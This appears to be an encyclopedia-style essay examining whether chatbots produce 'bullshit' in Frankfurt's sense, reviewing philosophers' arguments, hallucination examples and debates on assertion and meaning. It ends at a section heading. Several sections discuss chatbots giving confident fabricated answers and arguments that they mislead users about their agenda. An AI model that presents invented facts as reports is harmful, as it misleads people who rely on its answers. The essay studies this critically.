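# Bullshit, indifference to truth and careless speech in language models

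## What is speech that is indifferent to truth?

Bullshit, as philosophers use the word, is speech produced without concern for whether it is true or false, so it may turn out to be either. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the word this sense in 1986, to describe talk that is neither honest nor quite a lie. More recently, several philosophers have applied his analysis to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They claim that whether a statement is true makes no difference to whether a model produces it, a property one can call truth-indifference. Critics answer that a program has no mind and therefore no attitude to truth, or that developers now train models in ways that tie answers to facts.

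One example of this kind of text comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which compares language models to students who guess at a hard exam question and hand in something plausible. It reports what three chatbots answered when asked for the title of the dissertation by Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed in 2002 at Carnegie Mellon University. The title is wrong and so is the year, since Kalai finished in 2001. DeepSeek named a dissertation on algebraic methods at Harvard in 2005, and Llama named one on games at MIT in 2007.

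On the traditional definition of lying, ChatGPT lied when it gave the wrong title only if it believed the title was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) breaks this definition into four conditions: a liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing that the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, but the prisoner has still lied. A politician who warns of an enemy's weapons and sincerely believes in them has not lied, even if the weapons turn out not to exist.

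Some philosophers would drop the intention to deceive from the definition of lying. A review of Andreas Stokke's book *Lying and Insincerity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses the witness in the *Godfather* films who swears in court that he never knew any godfather, when everyone present knows that he did. He can hardly hope to fool anyone, yet he seems to be lying. Stokke therefore requires only that a liar put a statement forward for official acceptance and believe it is false. The second requirement is the one that matters for ChatGPT, because nothing in the exchange suggests that the program had the right title and gave another.

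"Mistake" sounds better, but it doesn't fit well either. Someone who is honestly mistaken about a dissertation's title has, say, misread a catalogue or misremembered a conversation, and will probably give the same wrong title if asked again. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a companion article for general readers, reports that a widely used chatbot confidently gave three different titles for Kalai's dissertation, all wrong. It did the same with his birthday, so the answers don't seem to have come from one consistent error.

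### The liar and the bullshitter

Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* describes speech that is indifferent to truth. He gives the example of a Fourth of July orator who talks about a great and blessed country whose founders, guided by God, made a new beginning for mankind. The orator wants his listeners to see him as a patriot with deep feelings and the right balance of humility and pride. He does not much care what they conclude about the founders or God's part in American history. He isn't lying, because he isn't trying to make them believe anything he thinks is false.

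Frankfurt thought this example fit an older definition of humbug, by the philosopher Max Black, in which the speaker misrepresents his own thoughts and feelings. But he thought Black had missed what is essential to bullshit, and he used an anecdote to identify it. Fania Pascal, who knew Ludwig Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s, was in a nursing home after having her tonsils out. When Wittgenstein called, she croaked that she felt like a dog that had been run over. He was disgusted, and told her that she did not know what a run-over dog feels like.

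Frankfurt half suspects that Wittgenstein was joking, but he takes the story at face value. On his reading, Wittgenstein objected that Pascal had made a specific claim about her feeling without trying to find out whether it was correct. She was not lying, because she really did feel bad, nor had she made a hasty error, as one might in adding up a bill. Frankfurt calls Pascal's "indifference to how things really are" the essence of bullshit.

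Bullshit can therefore be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy but is still faulty because of how someone made it. Because the fault lies in how bullshit is produced, a person can repeat it without being a bullshitter. In an example from Cardiff University's *Bullshit You Can Believe In*, readers who trust a reputable newspaper repeat a fake story that it printed in error, so they are speaking bullshit that someone else produced.

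A liar must have a view about what is true, because he means to steer people away from it and his lie has to fit the surrounding truths to work. The bullshitter can make up the surroundings as well, and he attends to the facts only as far as he needs to in order to get away with what he says. The liar conceals that he is leading his audience away from the truth, while the bullshitter conceals that the truth of his statements is of no central interest to him. Frankfurt argued that this indifference makes bullshit a greater enemy of truth than lying. He also thought bullshit was unavoidable whenever people have to talk about things they know too little about.

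### Four conditions, and two that give trouble

Stokke has condensed Frankfurt's account into four conditions:

1. The bullshitter does not care whether what she says is true or false.
2. She does not care what her audience believes.
3. She intends her audience to think that she is not bullshitting.
4. Nobody can bullshit and lie in the same statement.

The orator meets the first three if we take the second to be about the topic of the speech. He does care a great deal about what his listeners believe about him.

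Pascal's remark is harder to fit to these conditions. She could meet the first, at least as Wittgenstein heard her, but it is implausible that she meant to deceive him about what she was doing. Frankfurt says that she was very likely just trying, a bit clumsily, to be colourful or good-humoured. Yet a few pages later he writes that the bullshitter *necessarily* tries to deceive us about his enterprise, and calls this his only indispensable mark. Either the third condition is too strong, or Pascal's remark was not bullshit and the anecdote meant to reveal the essence of bullshit is not an example of it.

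Frankfurt had a reason for requiring something like an intent to deceive. In what he calls a bull session, friends try out opinions on religion, politics or sex to hear how they sound, and everyone understands that nobody is committed to what they say. The talk is to some degree unconstrained by truth, but it isn't bullshit because there is no pretence. A definition that mentioned only indifference would include these conversations. A weaker condition, that the statement must come across as a report of how things are, would exclude them without requiring a plan to deceive. Pascal's remark came across that way, at least to Wittgenstein. A chatbot's answer that supplies a title, a university and a year does too, and we can say so without first deciding whether a chatbot intends anything.

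Even Frankfurt gave up the fourth condition, in a 2002 reply to a critic, as Stokke and Fallis (2025) recall in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*. His example was advertisers, who generally decide what to say without caring what the truth is. Sometimes they also know that the product is worse than they claim, and then they are lying as well. Stokke and Fallis add a variation on the orator. Suppose she tells the story of George Washington and the cherry tree after doing enough research to be sure it is a legend. She is lying, because she asserts what she believes to be false. But she tells the story to look patriotic, and would have told it for the same reason if she had believed it.

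Stokke and Fallis propose that a speaker is not guided by the truth if she would make a statement for the same reasons whether she believed or disbelieved it. They apply this test to two liars. Louise tells a customer that it is always raining in Chicago, which she does not believe, to sell him an umbrella. Jerry turns down a dinner invitation by pretending that he is seeing his mother. Louise is plausibly not guided by the truth, since she would make the same pitch for the same reason if it were true. If Jerry really were seeing his mother, he would have a different reason for saying so, which is that it was true, so he is lying but not bullshitting. Stokke and Fallis admit that the distinction is delicate, and that Jerry too would be bullshitting if his overriding aim were just to get out of the dinner. Zubia Landa (2025) observes in *On bullshit and lies* that philosophers have still not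 agreed on a definition of bullshit.

### Being right, and caring about being right

Much of the trouble in applying these ideas to machines comes from confusing four properties. A statement is accurate if it matches the facts. A speaker is truth-sensitive if she is disposed to say something different when the available evidence about what is true is different. Concern for truth is the wish to tell the truth. The fourth property is concealment, which occurs when a speaker lacks that wish and hides this. Honest, well-informed people are usually accurate, truth-sensitive and concerned for truth, with nothing to conceal, so in ordinary life we rarely need to ask which of these properties we are relying on.

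Being accurate, being sensitive to the truth, wanting to tell it and hiding a lack of concern for it do not always go together. Sartre's prisoner was accurate by accident. The politician who believed in the weapons was wrong, but may have followed his evidence faithfully. Frankfurt borrows from Augustine the figure of the pure liar, who tells falsehoods for the joy of it. The pure liar is highly sensitive to the truth, because he has to work out what is true in order to avoid saying it, but he has no wish to tell it. A thermometer is also sensitive, since its reading changes with the temperature, but it has no desires. A devoted reader of horoscopes may want very much to say what is true, yet go on saying the same thing whatever the evidence. The friends in the bull session openly put aside their concern for truth for an evening.

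Truth-sensitivity in this sense is close to what Stokke and Fallis are testing for, but their test depends on the speaker's *reasons*. Jerry would say the same sentence about his mother whether or not it was true, so an observer who recorded only his words would take him to be as indifferent as Louise. An observer of a chatbot is mostly in the same position. The observer can easily change the evidence the program receives and see whether its answer changes, but it is much less clear how to find out its reasons, or whether it has any.

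### How a language model produces an answer

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word, across an enormous collection of writing. Each wrong prediction leads to a small adjustment to the model's numbers. The trained model can then take any text and assign a probability to every possible next piece. To write an answer, it picks one of the likelier pieces, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

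The selection, called sampling, is usually partly random, which helps to explain the three different dissertation titles. When nearly all the probability falls on one continuation, as it presumably does after "The capital of France is", the answer rarely changes. When the probability is spread over many titles that a computer scientist might have chosen, each attempt can produce a new one. The changing answers are decent evidence that the model's answer to this question did not depend on anything about Kalai's actual dissertation. They are not evidence about its answer on the capital of France, since a model could well be sensitive to truth on some subjects and not on others.

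Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model answers. Developers may reward answers that people rate highly, or answers that pass a check, such as matching the known result of a calculation. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news story about that year's International AI Safety Report, reports that efforts to improve models increasingly focus on this stage. Many chatbots can also use search tools. The program writes a query, and the documents it retrieves are added to the text it continues from, so an answer about a dissertation can draw on a library catalogue.

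The usual technical name for an answer like ChatGPT's is a hallucination. OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". This definition covers what a statement is like but not how it was produced, so it only partly overlaps with Frankfurt's category. If a model repeats a misprint from a catalogue record it has looked up, the answer is plausible and false, but it would have been right had the record been right. If a model guesses a title and happens to be correct, there is no hallucination, but Frankfurt's complaint about how the statement was made still applies.

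Hallucinations have become less common, according to the summary of the International AI Safety Report in Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape*. This makes the models' output more accurate, but how far the models have also become more sensitive to truth depends on what changed inside them, or in the tools around them, to reduce hallucinations.

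## Why do some philosophers say chatbots bullshit?

Many philosophers have argued that the output of language models is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, according to the University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit*. "ChatGPT is bullshit", a 2024 paper by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater of the University of Glasgow, set off much of the recent debate. Earlier writers had also used the word, but they disagreed about whether the bullshitter was the program, the person using it or the company that built it. The Glasgow philosophers make some use of all three answers.

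### The first commentators

OpenAI's GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT released in 2020, continued whatever text a user gave it. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) tested it on the openings of very short stories. In one, a thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis called the model "a fluent spouter of bullshit", but their complaint was mostly that it did not understand the world. Their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay, who ran the tests for them, came closer to Frankfurt's idea of bullshit as indifference to truth. He compared GPT-3 to an improv actor who never breaks character and fakes whatever he doesn't know, and wrote that it doesn't "care" about getting the right answer.

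The philosopher Raphaël Millière made the connection to Frankfurt explicit a few weeks later, in Nautilus' *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* (2020). He granted that GPT-3 does not intend to deceive or convince anyone, but thought its lack of intrinsic concern for truth or falsity was enough to make it "an artificial bullshit engine".

The word "bullshit" spread when ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, but people meant different things by it. Gorrieri (2024), in *Is ChatGPT Full of Bullshit?*, counts the business scholar Ethan Mollick among those who used it to mean nonsense. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor used it in Frankfurt's sense, which they took to be speech intended to persuade without regard for the truth. In AI as Normal Technology's *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator*, they judged ChatGPT the greatest bullshitter ever, because developers train such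 models to produce plausible text. Narayanan added in a 2023 interview, The Markup's *Decoding the Hype About AI*, that ChatGPT often produces true statements "as a side effect of being plausible and persuasive".

If bullshit is speech intended to persuade, someone must have that intention. In *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting* (Undark, 2023), the biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu concede that bullshitting may imply a kind of agency that AI systems lack, but they argue that the intent can belong to a system's creators. On their view, an algorithm bullshits when its creators design it to impress or persuade people without taking care to maximize the truth or consistency of its output.

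This version of the charge doesn't require the chatbot to have a mind. It also depends on what the particular developer did. If a developer took great care over accuracy and its chatbot still occasionally invented a dissertation title, the answer would be wrong, but Bergstrom and Ogbunu would have no grounds for calling it bullshit.

### Soft bullshit

Frankfurt wavers on whether a bullshitter must intend to deceive. In response, Hicks, Humphries and Slater propose that bullshit in general is any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. They call it *hard* bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about his or her agenda, and *soft* bullshit if the speaker has no such intention.

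One reason to count soft bullshit as bullshit is that it covers advertising, which Frankfurt thought was full of classic examples. Marlboro's advertisements suggested that smokers are as brave as cowboys. It is hard to argue that the advertisers were pretending to believe this, since people expect advertisers to mislead. Another reason is the harm that worried Frankfurt. He thought civilized life depends on respect for the distinction between true and false, and that people lose this respect when they treat bullshit as harmless. Someone who talks for the sake of talking, without caring whether it is true, seems to do the same damage as someone with a hidden agenda. The general definition is also convenient, because we can often tell that a speaker doesn't care about the truth without knowing what else he wants.

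This definition is so wide that it covers some odd cases. It makes the talk in Frankfurt's bull session soft bullshit, although he deliberately excluded such talk. It would seem to cover a novelist's sentences as well.

The three philosophers argue that ChatGPT fits the definition whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, then it trivially does not intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to whether its statements are true. If it does have intentions, they say we should look at what its makers designed it to do, which is to produce text that readers cannot distinguish from a human's. In that case, it aims to be convincing rather than accurate. They conclude that it is a soft bullshitter either way.

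Strictly, the two cases together show at most that ChatGPT bullshits in the general sense, and they leave open whether the bullshit is soft or hard. Soft bullshit requires the absence of any intention to mislead, and if ChatGPT has intentions, it might have that one. This gap is easy to repair, and the paper goes on to discuss hard bullshit separately. The second case relies on a more substantial premise, that these models are designed to aim only at plausibility. How far their training supports this is disputed.

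Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT can be indifferent to truth and still often be right. If the people who wrote its training material were right more often than chance, then being true can make a sentence a likely continuation of a text. A program that picks likely continuations will then also be right more often than chance, without intending to be. Human bullshitters can also be right without intending to be, and good bullshit usually contains some truth because that helps make it convincing.

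Accuracy alone cannot settle whether a chatbot is indifferent to the truth. A good record of accuracy doesn't prove that a speaker cares about the truth, but the reply leaves open how good that record can get before indifference stops being a believable explanation of it.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater agree that it would be absurd to call a rock a bullshitter, although a rock can't care about truth either. A book may contain bullshit without being a bullshitter. They argue that ChatGPT is different because it produces text itself and appears to make statements independently of its users and designers. Its sentences are typically meaningful, and in their view its function is to give those sentences what the comedian Stephen Colbert called "truthiness", so it makes bullshit effective in a way that a pen or a dictionary does not.

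This rules out the rock, but it adds a condition to the definition. The text must now come across as a claim about how things are, as well as being produced without care for the truth. Gorrieri's example of the Library of Babel, a website of automatically generated text, shows why this matters. The website cares about truth no more than ChatGPT does, but nobody consults it for facts. If ChatGPT has no intentions, much of the case against it depends on how readers take its answers. Some critics go further and deny that a thing without a mind can be indifferent to anything.

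### The bullshit machine

Even if ChatGPT isn't a bullshitter, the person using it may be. Hicks, Humphries and Slater imagine a student who hands in an essay that ChatGPT wrote. They argue that if he cared about truth, he would not use a program notorious for making up sources, yet he wants his reader to believe the essay. He does care whether the essay suits the course, since a recipe for Bakewell tarts would not help him in philosophy of science.

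They also draw on Frankfurt's remark that bullshit remains bullshit when someone repeats it. The student who copies out ChatGPT's essay is therefore passing on bullshit, if it was bullshit to begin with. The three philosophers recognise that this leaves open who originated it. ChatGPT composed the sentences, so it is more than a pen, or a thesaurus used to fill an essay with fancy words. But it is less than a human bullshitter, who can start bullshitting on his own initiative. They call it a "bullshit machine" because it falls between the two.

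The argument works well for the student but badly for many other users. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an article by the same philosophers in Scientific American, describes a lawyer who used ChatGPT for research in 2023 and filed a brief citing cases that did not exist. He was careless, but he had good reason to want the cases to be real. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash also wants to know the answer, and may not plan to show it to anyone else. If these people receive bullshit, it must come from the program or its makers.

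### Does a chatbot mislead people about its agenda?

Hicks, Humphries and Slater admit that the case for hard bullshit is more contested. They don't think ChatGPT has intentions in precisely the way humans do, but they suggest two ways it could have something close enough to them.

One argument is based on function. Training resembles artificial selection, because developers keep adjusting a model towards text that reads like a human's. Some philosophers of mind think that selection gives a thing a purpose, as a heart has the purpose of pumping blood, and that the aims of people and animals ultimately rest on such purposes. If so, ChatGPT's purpose is to present itself as a partner in conversation. The Glasgow philosophers take this to be an attempt to make readers think that a being with intentions and beliefs produced the text.

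The other argument uses Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires because doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Anyone who assumes that ChatGPT wants to tell the truth will predict it badly, they argue. Assuming that it hallucinates is no better, since this suggests correcting its beliefs and fixing its inputs, which they thought had had limited success at best. If we assume instead that it wants to pass for a normal speaker, we should expect it to make up whatever sounds about right, and we will better predict where it goes wrong. The argument depends on the accuracy of these predictions, which we can check against later models.

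The argument from function has a gap, because imitating a speaker is different from deceiving people into thinking they are dealing with one. Engineers may refine a synthesizer's violin setting until it sounds just like a violin, but it deceives no one who can see the keyboard. ChatGPT's users are generally in a similar position, because they have opened a product that its maker presents as AI. Gorrieri notes that by October 2024 the chat window also carried a message that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Most people who type a question into ChatGPT know that they aren't writing to a person, though labels don't work on everyone. A Google employee, for example, came to believe that one of the company's chatbots was sentient.

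Users who know they are dealing with a program may still wrongly suppose that its makers built it, like a calculator, to give correct answers. That belief bears more closely on Frankfurt's concern. The chat window's warning that the program can make mistakes does little to change it, because a careful librarian can make mistakes too. Gorrieri calls the warning the closest thing to an admission of indifference to truth, and suspects that it is there mainly to protect OpenAI from liability.

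However, a user's false impression makes an answer hard bullshit only if somebody intends to create or exploit that impression. A chatbot can have the function of sounding human without anyone having that intention. A company that knowingly encouraged people to mistake plausibility for accuracy would have it, and so does a student who removes every sign of ChatGPT from his essay. Hicks, Humphries and Slater hold that somebody attempts to deceive "somewhere along the line", and that this justifies calling the output hard bullshit, whoever makes the attempt. It would be safer to say that some of the output is hard bullshit, depending on who presents it to whom and how.

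Gorrieri reaches a similar conclusion without requiring an intention to deceive. On her account, a bullshitter disregards whether a statement is true, doesn't disclose this, and serves an ulterior motive. The motive can be someone else's, as when a copywriter's slogans benefit the client or a Fourth of July orator seeks votes for his wife. ChatGPT, she argues, serves OpenAI's interest in keeping users in the chat, and she sees signs of this in lines like "Enjoy your flavorful Roasted Salmon!" after a recipe. She also argues that ChatGPT could have disclosed its disregard for truth, since it readily added a warning about law and responsibility when she asked about psychedelic mushrooms.

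Gorrieri's requirements state more exactly Bergstrom and Ogbunu's idea that the intent lies with the makers. But the motive and the silence she requires also fit the publisher of a good encyclopedia, who wants to keep its readers and doesn't remind them on every page that it may be wrong. Her argument therefore depends mostly on the first requirement. She supports it by describing how models pick likely words, and with another question about mushrooms. She asked ChatGPT twice for the biggest one that ever existed. The first answer was a 25-kilogram fly agaric in Australia, and the second was an 11-kilogram beefsteak fungus. Like the changing titles of Kalai's dissertation, these answers are good evidence only about the question she asked.

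### The dispute over "hallucination"

Researchers were already using "hallucination" in work on language processing and image enhancement in the 1980s, according to Undark. In Scientific American, Hicks, Humphries and Slater object to the term because hallucinating is a failure of perception. They give the example of Macbeth, who sees a dagger floating towards him. His eyes normally show him what is there, but this time something has gone wrong. A language model has no perceptions that could go wrong, and it produces false statements by the same process as true ones. The three philosophers therefore say it is bullshitting even when it is right.

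Some writers prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination". It is the psychiatric term for unknowingly filling a gap in memory with a false recollection. Bergstrom and Ogbunu think it fits better, since models do fill gaps in their training data. But in medicine both words refer to the results of a malfunction, and ChatGPT is working as designed when it gives the population of Mars as 2.5 billion. The Glasgow philosophers add that "confabulation" suggests that the program makes things up only when it is wrong, and otherwise tries to pass on what it knows. They reject "lie" because they see no sign that ChatGPT keeps track of the truth, as a liar must.

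These philosophers say the choice of word matters for several reasons. A misleading term gives the public a wrong idea of how the technology works. Psychological language encourages people to see a mind in the program, a tendency called the ELIZA effect after a 1960s chatbot. It may also shift blame from programmers and users to the machine. And it can lead engineers to try the wrong remedy, since the obvious fix for hallucinated sources is to connect the program to real ones.

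The Bachelor's *Humility and hallucinations* (2026), an opinion piece about the paper by Kalai and colleagues, repeats the complaint that "hallucinate" suggests a perceptual or cognitive process that occasionally malfunctions. This may not matter much for technical purposes. OpenAI's definition of the word doesn't mention perception, and engineers talk about a computer's memory without implying that it remembers as people do. The associations could well mislead the general public, but Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue for this from examples and do not test how people understand "hallucinate" or "bullshit".

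"Bullshit" also can't simply replace "hallucination", because the Glasgow philosophers apply it to everything ChatGPT produces, so anyone counting a chatbot's errors still needs another word for them. It isn't obvious that "bullshit" avoids the ELIZA effect either, since bullshitters are usually people. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, treat hallucinating, confabulating and bullshitting as mental metaphors, and argue that none of them helps us understand why chatbots get facts wrong. "Bullshit machine" is less open to this criticism than "bullshitter", since it at least describes the chatbot as a machine.

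### When to call bullshit

Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, asks what it means to call bullshit on an AI program and when it is a good idea to do so. Tigard thinks recent accounts are too quick to conclude that language models are bullshitting, since the models lack the aims that Frankfurt ascribes to bullshitters. Tigard also sees no pressing need to stop people from talking to chatbots if they benefit from it and come to no harm.

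You can accept this practical advice and still think the charge is true. Narayanan and Kapoor, who made it in the strongest terms, also listed uses for which ChatGPT's indifference to truth hardly matters. Fiction doesn't need to be true. In translation, they thought, the training text contains something like a source of truth. A programmer who asks for help with a bug can usually check the suggestion easily. A patient would find it harder to check a drug regimen that a chatbot has made up for the doctor in the next room, the case that worried Bergstrom and Ogbunu.

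## Can a system without a mind be indifferent to truth?

A student who shrugs when his tutor asks whether his essay is accurate is indifferent to truth. His shrug expresses an attitude, and if indifference is always an attitude, a system without a mind cannot have it. If indifference is just the absence of concern for truth, such a system is indifferent, but so is a teapot. Unless chatbots have minds, the claim that they bullshit therefore needs a definition of indifference that doesn't require an attitude but does require more than a lack of concern.

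Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, raises two objections of this kind to Hicks, Humphries and Slater. They use "indifferent" in the negative sense, so any speaker with no attitudes counts as a soft bullshitter. Fisher points out that one could instead require a positive attitude of indifference, which such a speaker would lack. Wyatt, in *Output first*, relays a point from the philosophers Gunkel and Coghlan that supports this requirement: a human bullshitter can at least care about the truth, while it is highly contentious whether a language model can.

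Fisher accepts the negative reading for the sake of argument, because she thinks it has another problem. Soft bullshit is an utterance whose *speaker* is indifferent to its truth, and a mindless thing may not be a speaker. The wind in the trees can sound like someone saying "shhh", and stones on a beach can happen to spell "hi", but nobody has said anything. On the standard view, which goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, saying something requires the right kind of intention. If a model has no intentions, it says nothing, so there is nothing for it to be indifferent about.

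In a looser sense of "say", a sign says "Exit" whatever anyone intends by it. Fisher accepts that we might sensibly use this sense for a model's sentences. But bullshitting is an activity, so she thinks Hicks, Humphries and Slater still have to show that the model can be a speaker.

### Is a chatbot a speaker?

Philosophers usually discuss this as a question about assertion, which is roughly the act of putting something forward as true. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that our concept of assertion involves deciding to say something that may or may not match what you believe. A chatbot without beliefs or decisions could not do that. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, thinks that defenders of chatbot assertion have a good reply, based on Freiman and Miller's example of an airport loudspeaker. Passengers learn the same thing in the same way whether an employee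 or a computer makes the announcement. Calling the computer's version a "quasi-assertion" doesn't show that it works any differently.

Almotahari still denies that present-day models can assert, using an argument from ethics. When people pass on knowledge by telling each other things, the speaker typically considers the hearer's purposes and tries to get things right for her. Almotahari calls this discursive respect. In a joint project, anyone who receives such respect ought to return it. But we owe chatbots no such respect, so they cannot be showing us any. Almotahari concludes that chatbots can't be cooperative speakers and therefore can't assert, since assertion requires the ability to speak cooperatively.

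Almotahari's argument is awkward for the Glasgow philosophers, even if you doubt that we can be so sure of what we owe before we know what chatbots are like. One of its premises adapts the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". Hicks, Humphries and Slater think this lack of concern makes ChatGPT a bullshitter, whereas Almotahari thinks it prevents ChatGPT from asserting anything. A human bullshitter can still assert things, because he could speak cooperatively and chooses not to.

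Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an entity can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it interacts with can sanction it. They argue that a model that has only been pretrained fails the first requirement. A model trained further to be correct, or to stay close to its sources, may meet it, but they think such a model still isn't open to sanction. On this view, models that have only been pretrained, which best fit the description of a machine aimed only at plausible text, are also the furthest from asserting anything.

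Models behave in some ways like speakers who follow the rules of assertion. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tested 12 models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining", which could be true but are very odd to assert. The models largely recognised the oddity. They followed a norm of assertion in the speaker's role but did not use it in the listener's role, and their written reasoning suggested that they were recalling a rule about such sentences. This is evidence that models have learned the pattern of assertion, but it doesn't show that they are answerable for what they say, as Butlin and Viebahn require.

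If nobody is answerable for a chatbot's statements, people who rely on them have a problem. Butlin and Viebahn note that people can use AI systems to make assertions by proxy, which would leave a human speaker to hold responsible. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* (Löhr, 2025) argues that treating chatbots as proxies does not close this responsibility gap, and that responsibility seems to fall on the chatbot itself. So either chatbots don't speak, or we need a broader notion of responsibility. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) finds weighty considerations both for and against the view that chatbots make assertions, so a version of the bullshit charge that doesn't depend on whether they do would be useful.

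### Mindless bullshitting

Fisher offers an account of bullshitting that doesn't require a mind. She notes two ways in which a chatbot resembles a human bullshitter and differs from the wind. Its sentences function as contributions to a conversation, since "The capital of France is Paris" conveys an answer to someone who has just asked. This is no accident, because developers designed the system to respond convincingly. Fisher therefore replaces the indifferent speaker with a process. A model engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it answers a fact-seeking prompt with propositional content (something that can be true or false) without having assessed whether it is true.

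The restriction to fact-seeking prompts excludes fiction, which the Glasgow definition did not, though it may exclude too much. Someone who asks for a wedding toast isn't seeking facts, but if the toast includes an invented history of the village church, the guests may well believe it.

By Fisher's definition, a model that only generates likely next words is bullshitting, no matter how often it is right. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. Its answer was that he fell in at a garden party in the summer of 1992, that foliage had probably hidden the edge of the pond, and that he climbed out smiling in front of the photographers. When she sent the same prompt in November, its answer was that no such incident was widely known or documented, and that she might be misremembering.

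It seemed to Fisher that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers, but she doesn't insist on this explanation, and one answer from each month can't establish it. The difference could be due to chance in the sampling. OpenAI could also have trained the model to respond more cautiously to questions that presuppose a strange event, in which case the November answer might have involved no more checking than the October one. Her definition depends on a process that users normally can't see.

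The example illustrates Fisher's main conclusion that language models can bullshit but need not. A system could compare a draft with online sources before showing it to the user, and remove or flag whatever doesn't match. It could also recognise a factual question at the start and send it to something other than a language model. For example, ChatGPT's plug-in for Wolfram|Alpha, a program that computes answers from stored data, could work out the distance between two cities from their coordinates. Fisher thinks ChatGPT was not bullshitting when it used the plug-in. She says much the same of systems that retrieve a statement from an outside source and present it to the user.

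Fisher argues that the bullshitting can stop even if the answers are false and the sources are poor, because people who state beliefs based on poor evidence are mistaken but aren't bullshitters. That is right about people who trust their evidence, but it is less clear about someone who grabs the first website he finds so that he can say he looked it up. He has consulted a source, but he seems no more concerned with the truth than before.

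### When the checker is another language model

Fisher mentions methods in which other language models check whether a set of reference texts contains a statement, verbatim or in paraphrase. These methods create a puzzle for her definition, because the checking model is also answering a fact-seeking prompt, such as "Does this passage support this claim?" If it answers "yes" by generating likely next words, then its verdict is also mindless bullshitting, and it is hard to see how that could count as an assessment of the first model's statement. Adding a third model to check the second would raise the same question.

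A program like Wolfram|Alpha avoids the regress because it calculates the distance instead of predicting what someone would write about it. The language model must still translate the question correctly and report the result accurately, but at least the calculation doesn't depend on which wording is likely.

When the checker is a language model, it seems better to ask what its verdict depends on. Suppose a passage says a bridge opened in 1932, and we change the date to 1935 without changing the claim being checked against it. A useful checker will change its verdict, while one that approves whatever sounds authoritative will not, and so adds nothing to the review. Two models trained on much the same text may also share misconceptions, so their agreement can be weak evidence when neither consults anything else.

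However, if a checking model can assess a claim merely because its verdict depends on the evidence, then the model that wrote the answer might also be able to do so, without a separate checking stage. Whether a model bullshits would then depend less on whether it has a verification procedure than on whether it is sensitive to truth.

### Meaning and make-believe

Fisher's definition doesn't require a speaker, but it requires sentences that are true or false, and some philosophers deny that chatbots produce any. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) gives the example of a speaker, Sita, whose ambiguous sentence could mean either that Frank used a briefcase to hit a boy or that he hit a boy who was holding one. What she has said seems to depend on what she intended. When a program with no intentions produces the same sentence, nothing comparable determines which meaning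 it has.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, gives other arguments for the same conclusion. On some theories, words refer to things only through the right causal or social connections, which a chatbot may lack. On others, speech has meaning because speakers follow conventions, and you follow a convention only if you could have done otherwise, as when people drive on the left but not when a heart pumps blood. If any of these arguments works, ChatGPT's account of John Major's fall had no literal meaning, so it was not literally false, a hallucination or bullshit.

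Mallory accepts that the output of existing chatbots is literally meaningless, but thinks any good theory must explain how people learn from it. Someone who asks Siri, Apple's voice assistant, for the capital of Burkina Faso and hears "Ouagadougou" has learned something. Mallory's explanation is that we engage in make-believe. In a children's game the carpet can be lava, and on stage a banana can be Brutus's dagger, regardless of what the farmer who grew it intended. The carpet and the banana are props, objects whose real features determine what the players are supposed to imagine. Mallory considers a chatbot's text a prop too, which we use to imagine that someone is talking to us.

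Games like this can teach us about the real world. If someone tells you that Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot, they are asking you to imagine Italy as a boot, and you learn roughly where the town is. Mallory compares chatbots in this respect to scientific instruments and measuring devices.

Mallory's account also gives a kinder explanation of a story about ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot. The secretary of its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, had watched him build it, yet she asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. He took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory thinks she could have imagined a listener while knowing that there was none. This is plausible for ELIZA, but a patient who asks a chatbot about a dose believes the answer and doesn't seem to be playing a game, even if he knows that no one is there.

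Fictionalism largely undercuts the charge that the chatbot is a bullshitter. Inside the game we usually imagine an adviser who is trying to help, and outside it there is only a prop, with no speaker. But we can still ask whether the prop is any good. The boot helps us find Crotone because Italy is shaped like one. A chatbot's text can inform us only if it depends in some suitable way on the facts, and the story of the pond did not. It was like a fuel gauge with a painted-on needle, which isn't bullshitting anyone, though a person who knowingly sells it as a working gauge might be.

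### Motives, functions and a compass

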